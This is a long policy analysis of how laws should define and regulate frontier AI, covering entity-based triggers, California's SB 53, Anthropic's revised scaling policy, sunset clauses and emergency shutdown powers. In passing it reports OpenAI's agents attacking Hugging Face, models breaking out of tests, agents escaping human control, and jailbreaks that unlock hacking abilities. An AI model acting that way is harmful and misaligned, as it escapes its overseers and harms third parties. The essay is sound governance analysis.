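The best models change every few months, but the companies that make them change much less. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan therefore propose that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research is, roughly, work on training general-purpose models meant to reason about as well as people do. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could count only spending on compute.

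Their main example is OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, and its performance improved further when it had more computing power for that reasoning. Many people had expected the next leap to come from a much larger training run instead. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. An entity-based trigger would have covered both models because the same company made them.

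They also expect training compute to become harder to count. A statute would have to specify whether the total includes compute used to generate synthetic data or to rerun training that failed partway. If models keep learning after release, the distinction between training and use may disappear. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might count as a frontier model in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

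Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where a failure of internal process can suddenly make a sound product dangerous. By contrast, a medicine already on sale doesn't usually become riskier because of something its manufacturer does later, so a drug regulator can approve products one at a time.

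An entity-based trigger leaves out small companies with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan see sparing small firms as an advantage, since it protects start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. That is reasonable as long as dangerous models remain expensive. But as hardware gets cheaper, companies can do larger training runs without reaching a spending threshold. At rental prices of about $140 million for 10^26 operations, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26. If chips did three times as much work per dollar, it would buy about 2 × 10^27, twenty times the threshold in the state laws, and a company could do all that training without coming under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators may have to revise the trigger, though less often than a compute threshold. They are probably right about the frequency, but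 the trigger would still miss any dangerous model whose developer spends too little to be covered.

SB 53's $500 million threshold for large frontier developers measures revenue instead of spending. It includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary that sells nothing. But an independent laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and has no product yet would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold and not California's. It would have only SB 53's lighter duties, even if it were training the most capable model in the world.

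California also adopted only part of the entity-based idea. The law considers a company's revenue only if the company meets the 10^26 compute threshold, and the company's safety framework has to address only its frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill. A small reasoning model like o1-mini could therefore fall outside the framework even if the largest AI company in the state had built it. Removing the compute test for models from companies that already qualify would close that gap without extending the law to more companies.

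### Definitions based on what a model can do

Legislators worried about models that help people build weapons could regulate models based on that capability. SB 53 describes catastrophic risk in language that won't age quickly. It covers, among other things, a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical or biological weapon. Expert-level help means much the same whether training the model took 10^26 operations or a thousandth of that. But California uses this language to specify what developers must assess, and uses compute and revenue to decide which developers must do so.

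The Center for Data Innovation also wants coverage to depend on capabilities, and it proposed a federal definition to that effect in August 2026. The definition would cover a distilled model with dangerous abilities and exclude a large but harmless one. It would also keep state definitions from diverging. The proposal includes regular updates, though, so the definition would still need revision, but Congress would not have to do it.

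Anthropic has tried to work with definitions of this kind for longer than any government. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk, has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. The wording is clear enough, but the company has struggled to tell when a model meets the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

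A court would face the same ambiguity with less expertise, and a developer would have a motive to preserve it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies will have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings them under the law. They add that these capabilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A law that applied only after someone had proved the danger would come too late to help collect the evidence.

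Legislators could reduce both problems by putting the burden of proof on developers. A developer would owe the extra duties unless it could show that its model lacked the capability, so it would no longer benefit from not knowing what the model could do. Anthropic has voluntarily done something similar, applying stronger safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. But the law would still need some way to decide who has to run the tests, since it would be unreasonable to make every student with a small model prove that the model can't build a weapon. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using compute to decide, calling for mandatory third-party testing in four areas of risk for models "above a threshold of compute" (quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, 2026).

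Capability definitions also need maintenance. Anthropic's February 2026 policy set a threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the progress of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, which are very different. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic clarified the wording on 2 April, 37 days after the policy took effect, and revised a biological and chemical weapons threshold on 26 May. A company could make those corrections in weeks, but if the same phrases had been in a statute, the legislature would have had to amend it or leave a judge to guess what it meant.

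### Duties that developers fill in themselves

A legislature can avoid writing the technical detail at all. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The developer must describe how it:

- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them
- reduces the risks it finds, and reviews that work before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
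- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- handles serious incidents, and risks from its own internal use of models
- decides when to update the framework

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the unredacted text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

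In Carnegie's report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues describe the reasoning behind this as "trust but verify". Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check the claims. This suits a technology whose risks change quickly. Anthropic recalls that when it wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code and operate computers. Tests fixed in a 2023 statute would have been written for chatbots. Even Anthropic had trouble keeping its own policy current. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

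The EU reaches a similar result through its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter write their own framework and must reassess it at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. They send each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why. The code can also change without an amendment to the Act. The Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating reviews of the code but sets no interval for them.

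The European version has stronger legal backing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whether or not it has signed the code. If a company wrote a weak framework, the AI Office could fine it for breaking the Act. California requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk and to do what they have promised, but it sets no minimum standard for those promises. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI complains that no American law requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. Legislators may never need to update a rule of this kind, but the framework it produces is of little value if the developer can write almost anything in it.

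### Private verifiers and regulatory markets

One answer is to have someone other than the developer keep the detailed standards current. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write the detailed rules, compete to find better and cheaper methods, and lose their licences if they failed to deliver the outcomes.

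Suppose the government required that no released model give an untrained person useful help with a biological weapon. One licensed body might rely on laboratory trials, while another might pay experts to attack the model's safeguards. If a new model made these methods useless, either body could change its own next week, and the legislature wouldn't have to change the requirement.

Companies could shop for the most lenient regulator, as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and revoking licences. That would work well for self-driving cars, where officials can count accidents. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because a lax regulator may have the same perfect record as an excellent one until it fails. The government would also need to inspect regulators' methods, which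 requires the expertise the scheme was supposed to supply.

An early draft of California's SB 813 was close to this model, but later versions moved well away from it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, shows that the early draft let the Attorney General designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators first weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed it. They also planned a state commission that would publish safety standards and review them every year, but later dropped it.

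Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the enacted text, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must review the criteria regularly. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Each verifier's first annual report is due no sooner than a year after its designation, so if the agency takes until the deadline, the first reports will be due no earlier than 2029.

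Independence will be difficult even for good verifiers. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. It also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. SB 813 lets a verifier accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Even so, a verifier with only five or six possible clients will hesitate to offend one.

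Other proposals give private bodies more authority. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Ball's proposed federal system as a marketplace of standards bodies that the government would license but not run. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that executive branch officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Every frontier developer would have to follow its rules but could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, but Lawfare argues that careful rules on governance and supervision can prevent this. Both schemes would revise standards faster than a legislature could, but they would depend on a public agency strong enough to overrule the private bodies.

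### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Developers can drop commitments from rules they write for themselves, as Anthropic did when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version took effect on 24 February without that commitment.

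The replacement depends on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it now promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic also promises to match their safety. Neither promise applies in a close race with a competitor that can't make that case.

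Anthropic had substantial reasons for changing its policy. It argues that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It could not say with confidence when a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including its main commitments, if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

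That defence is accurate, but it also shows the problem with relying on such a policy as regulation. The promise to pause would have mattered most if keeping it became expensive, and the company removed it before that happened. Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission. The company can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning, whereas changing a European compute threshold takes at least four months even when nobody objects.

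The Anthropic log lists three more versions in the 91 days after the rewrite, one of which gave the oversight trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Earlier revisions loosened some requirements. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed their security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, a change the company called minor. In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. Each change may have been sensible, but the ability to correct rules quickly also lets a company quickly relax rules it finds inconvenient.

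SB 53's duties to publish and justify changes are meant to discourage that. Anthropic did more than they require, releasing the new text with a long explanation and a record of earlier versions, so outsiders could see exactly what it had removed. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he credited it with breaking them openly instead of quietly. Publicity also gives legislators evidence that voluntary commitments won't hold under competition, and Amodei himself was asking for binding rules by June. Still, the criticism did not restore the pledge. A duty to give reasons works only if somebody has the power to reject bad ones, and nobody in California has that power.

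Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote, as voluntary. California regulates a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in which the company addresses SB 53. Any developer can likewise put its ambitious promises in a document it is free to abandon and more modest ones in the document the state can enforce. SB 53 may encourage this, because a company that promises more in its legal framework exposes itself to more penalties.

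SB 53 as enacted lets a large developer weaken its framework immediately and explain the change up to 30 days later. Legislators could keep most of that speed and still restrict weakening. A developer could strengthen its framework at once, but it would have to give 60 days' notice before weakening it, or persuade an independent verifier that the new version was at least as safe. Deciding which changes count as weakening would cause disputes, and developers might promise less at first to avoid the wait, so the rule would also need a minimum standard.

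## The case for legislating later, lightly or temporarily

A minimum standard for safety frameworks would have to specify which tests and safeguards are adequate, and many people doubt that any legislature knows enough to write one yet. Some would rely on existing law and voluntary commitments until there is better evidence. Others would stop the states from legislating until Congress has settled on a national rule, or would pass laws that expire. They all fear that a bad early law would be hard to repeal and would do more harm than a temporary gap.

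### Lock-in

Legislators who define frontier AI today can use only the evidence available now. If the definition turns out to be wrong, it stays in law until they change it, and by then companies have hired compliance staff to work with it, auditors sell services based on it, and other legislatures have copied it. Large developers may even want to keep a burdensome rule if it burdens newcomers more. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned in September 2026 that AI companies lobbying for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions could look like "moat digging", Mondaq reports. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) makes the more general argument that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear, mostly through general law such as liability and consumer protection.

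The 10^26 threshold is good evidence for lock-in because three states copied it even though it was a stopgap. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a failed Utah bill and the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also use it.

Colorado's experience is evidence against lock-in. Its 2024 AI Act gave companies whose AI systems help make decisions about people a duty of care to prevent discrimination. The governor signed a much lighter replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The EU also postponed its high-risk rules before they applied. Legislators can evidently undo an early AI law when it is expensive and powerful people object. A convenient number in a legal definition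 survives when it is inexpensive to comply with, because nobody objects strongly enough to challenge it. Lock-in is therefore a better argument against careless definitions than against legislating at all.

Waiting to legislate also allows changes that are hard to reverse. Companies release models and other businesses build on them. Once people have widely copied a model, nobody can reliably recall it, whereas a legislature can repeal a law. Bommasani and colleagues accept that early choices create lasting path dependence, citing the early internet, but they include engineers' choices as well as legislators'. They conclude that policymakers should assess risks early and build safety into the first designs.

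### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with advisers from 30 countries, popularised the term "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society unprepared, and it may then be too late to address some risks. Rapid progress makes the dilemma worse because a capability can appear before anyone has studied its dangers.

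Bengio and his colleagues gave both halves of the dilemma equal weight and did not recommend a particular policy, though the first half alone supports delay. They described ways to make the choice easier, such as setting up early-warning systems that trigger precautions when new evidence appears, or requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

Bommasani and colleagues go further and recommend "evidence-generating policy". The companies that build frontier models hold most of the evidence about them, so a legislature that waits may not learn much. If developers have to publish their safety practices and report incidents, and employees can speak up safely, the next legislature will have better information. The California report also rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, and accepts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison.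 It endorses no particular bill, but SB 53 adopted much of this approach.

A disclosure duty is a strong answer to people who want to wait for evidence. It imposes little burden if the risks turn out to be small, and it helps to reveal them if they are large. Legislators still have to write definitions, though. SB 53 produces evidence only about the incidents it defines, and its definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

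### Voluntary commitments in the United States

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the federal government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). No statute could have changed that easily, but the same flexibility lets the government shorten the testing period again without a vote.

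The public also can't judge how well the arrangement works. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models, partly so that Congress could draw on it when writing a law. Legislators are supposed to learn from a voluntary trial before they commit to a law, but they can't learn from this one if they don't see its terms or results.

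The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a public, one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

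On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| By | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

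If the companies keep to this, they will have external auditors about three months after signing, whereas Illinois's audit requirement, signed into law in July 2026, doesn't begin until January 2028. That is the best evidence so far that voluntary commitments can move faster than statutes. But the terms don't let an outsider reject a weak standard or a friendly auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a date. President Biden brokered voluntary commitments with a similar group of companies in 2023. Anthropic has since withdrawn its own promise to pause, which suggests that companies may abandon such commitments when they become expensive.

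The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute could protect companies that cooperate on safety, which their one-page accord can't do.

Existing law still applies in the meantime. Crowell & Moring mention investigations or lawsuits by private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. These parties can act without a definition of a frontier model. However, most of them act after something has gone wrong, which suits fraud or a faulty product better than a catastrophe.

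### Britain without a frontier AI law

The British government set out the case for relying on existing law in its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Under the plan, existing regulators would apply a few general principles within their own fields. Ministers argued that rigid new legislation could slow the country's response to technical change. Labour came to power in 2024 having promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by December 2026 its government had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

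Parliamentary pressure for an AI bill grew that autumn. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for new legislation covering the whole AI lifecycle, with an independent oversight body (Mondaq). In November the Commons committee on business and science called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The committee had heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

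UK ministers have kept their options open on legislation. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*). At the start of December, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He then asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), but announced no frontier AI bill.

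AISI is widely respected, but it has no legal right to test models. Anthropic didn't submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Mondaq calls a first for a major model. The Trump administration also temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI had resumed testing by 12 October, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both decisions came within a few months, and British officials had no legal power to overrule either. A British statute might not have overcome the American block, but it could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain.

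The government did find one quick way to legislate, which was to amend a bill already before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules from 2018 on protecting essential services. On 19 October, about three months after the Hugging Face attack, ministers tabled an amendment to it on AI cyber incidents, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Without that bill, they would have had to start with the consultation on a frontier AI law that they had been putting off.

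Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause was rushed in at the last substantive stage for amendments, with little chance of scrutiny. She reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere. She also cites GovAI research showing that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law when those UK delays occurred, so such a law can't explain the UK figure or most of the EU one.

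Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does too little. He works for a company that monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules. The clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident, but companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked the minister what kind of incident the clause would cover, the minister could not give an example on the spot. If the lock-in argument is right, we would expect roughly this problem from a definition written in a hurry.

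### One national rule before fifty

American technology companies have a further reason to want state legislatures to wait. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) figures cited in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Each law has its own definitions, which its legislature can amend at any time. Even if every state revised its law promptly, a company operating nationwide would face fifty revision cycles. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, says the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not" and argues that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses.

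His argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier AI, because the three state frontier laws use the same thresholds and exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

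Congress can override state AI laws but has not done so. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. The executive branch has since acted without new legislation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal regulation could implicitly override laws such as Colorado's.

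Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a shorter pause in their draft Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze. The signatories included Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill died after the White House called it "unfixable". In December, he said of a three-year ban in a federal bill, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The time horizon would grow almost fifty-fold in three years even on the slower of METR's trends.

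Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would bar new state duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the ban with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and she had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so a complete freeze now looks unlikely.

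A federal floor would give companies less than they want, since any state could still tighten the rules. But people who worry about lock-in ought to prefer it to a ban on state rules. Congress revises its laws more slowly than any state does. If it sets the only rule and gets the definition wrong, developers and the public have to wait for it to fix the mistake, and no state can try something better in the meantime.

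### Laws that expire

A legislature that is unsure of its evidence can also pass a law now and set a date for it to expire. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen analysed this approach in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). With a temporary statute, legislators act on what they know, see what happens, and decide again. Gersen thinks there may be a good case for preferring temporary laws when a risk has only recently come to light.

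A sunset clause also requires a law's supporters to win a majority to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to win one to repeal it. Supporters therefore have a reason to collect evidence that the law works, and legislators can't ignore the question of whether to renew it the way they can ignore California's annual advice on definitions.

Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply a new rule for a limited time to a limited group or place so that officials can evaluate the results before extending the rule to everyone. Frontier AI rules would be hard to test this way. Illinois, for example, will require audits that California doesn't, but the same few companies serve both states. An audit ordered in Illinois will also affect the models Californians use, so there is no comparison group.

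The record of sunset clauses is mixed, sometimes within a single law. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 an expiry date. In February 2010 the Senate extended three of them by voice vote, in a bill that had begun as a measure on Medicare payments to doctors. The National Security Agency was using one of the three to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress extended that power twice more in 2011, but ended the bulk collection when the power came up for renewal again in 2015. The sunset gave reformers their opportunity, but the crucial information came from Edward Snowden's leak two years earlier. A forced vote produces better law only if the evidence is available by then, so an expiring AI law would need reporting duties that start well before the expiry date.

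A useful law can also lapse when hardly anyone wants it to. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend federal security standards for facilities holding dangerous chemicals, but a senator objected to a quick vote and the standards expired in July 2023. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, lapsed in the autumn of 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it that November for less than three months. The June 2026 House draft on AI would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). After a lapse like that, legislators tend to set the next expiry date far enough away that they won't have to deal with it again.

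If SB 53, California's frontier AI law, had included a two-year sunset, it would expire at the end of 2027. Legislators would have to renew it before their session ended that summer, with only about 20 months of evidence. An unrelated dispute could block renewal and leave the state without incident reports just as models were becoming more dangerous.

The consequences of expiry matter as much as the date. States regain their powers when a freeze on state laws expires, but the expiry of a safety law frees developers from their duties, which gives them a strong reason to let it lapse. A legislature could avoid this by making only the compute threshold temporary and having it drop to a lower figure unless legislators vote again. The duties would then continue, and the companies with the most lobbyists would want the vote to take place.

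## The case for standing emergency powers

A threshold that expires on a set date forces legislators to vote, but they choose the date years ahead, without knowing when the evidence will change. A capability jump could come a week after the vote. Supporters of standing emergency powers therefore want the legislature to decide in advance who may stop a dangerous model, on what evidence and for how long, so that officials decide only when to act.

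Aviation regulators already have standing emergency powers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after its second crash, under general safety powers it had held for decades. Congress did not have to pass a law about the plane's software first. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that warning signs of models undermining human control have already appeared and that emergency protocols could limit the damage from a failure.

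A government without such a law will probably still act in an emergency, using powers that legislators granted for other purposes, as the United States did in June 2026.

### Export law as an emergency brake

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and the more widely available Claude Fable 5. The requirement took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

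Officials worried that a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, could give users access to its full hacking abilities. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised the problem, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence where exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce stretched both grounds. It had never treated an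 AI model itself as a controlled technology, and its published advice was that remote access to software was not an export. The regulation also applies to particular countries, which hardly explains a ban covering Canadians.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored access the next day. Legion then dropped its case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes, so the court never ruled on whether the letter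 was lawful.

The directive was far faster than any route to changing a compute threshold, but it was poorly matched to the risk. Americans could use the jailbreak as easily as foreigners, and export law let Commerce restrict only foreigners' access. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A safety law could have let officials restrict the model's hacking abilities for everyone and leave the rest of the model running.

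The process also drew complaints from both parties in Congress. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler added that developers now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they ignored the president's voluntary testing scheme. His remark suggests that developers may face pressure to take part.

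Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had no option but to issue one-off private orders. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. The dispute was therefore mostly about what legal form the power should take.

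### Three American proposals and a European power

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and over the summer companies disclosed other cases of models breaking out of tests. These incidents persuaded more lawmakers that the government might need to stop a model quickly, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* links several bills to them. But the idea was already around before the attack became public, since the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is date-stamped 13 July.

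| | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence needed | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | A hearing in the department, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident", such as a loss of control, has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that the incident occurred | No limit | Reconsideration within days; federal appeals court |
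| California's recommendations | An emergency | The state | None given in the governor's announcement | None given | None given |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Reasons that can withstand review in court | No limit | EU courts |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill numbered H.R. 9925, has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company:

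1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier.
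4. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
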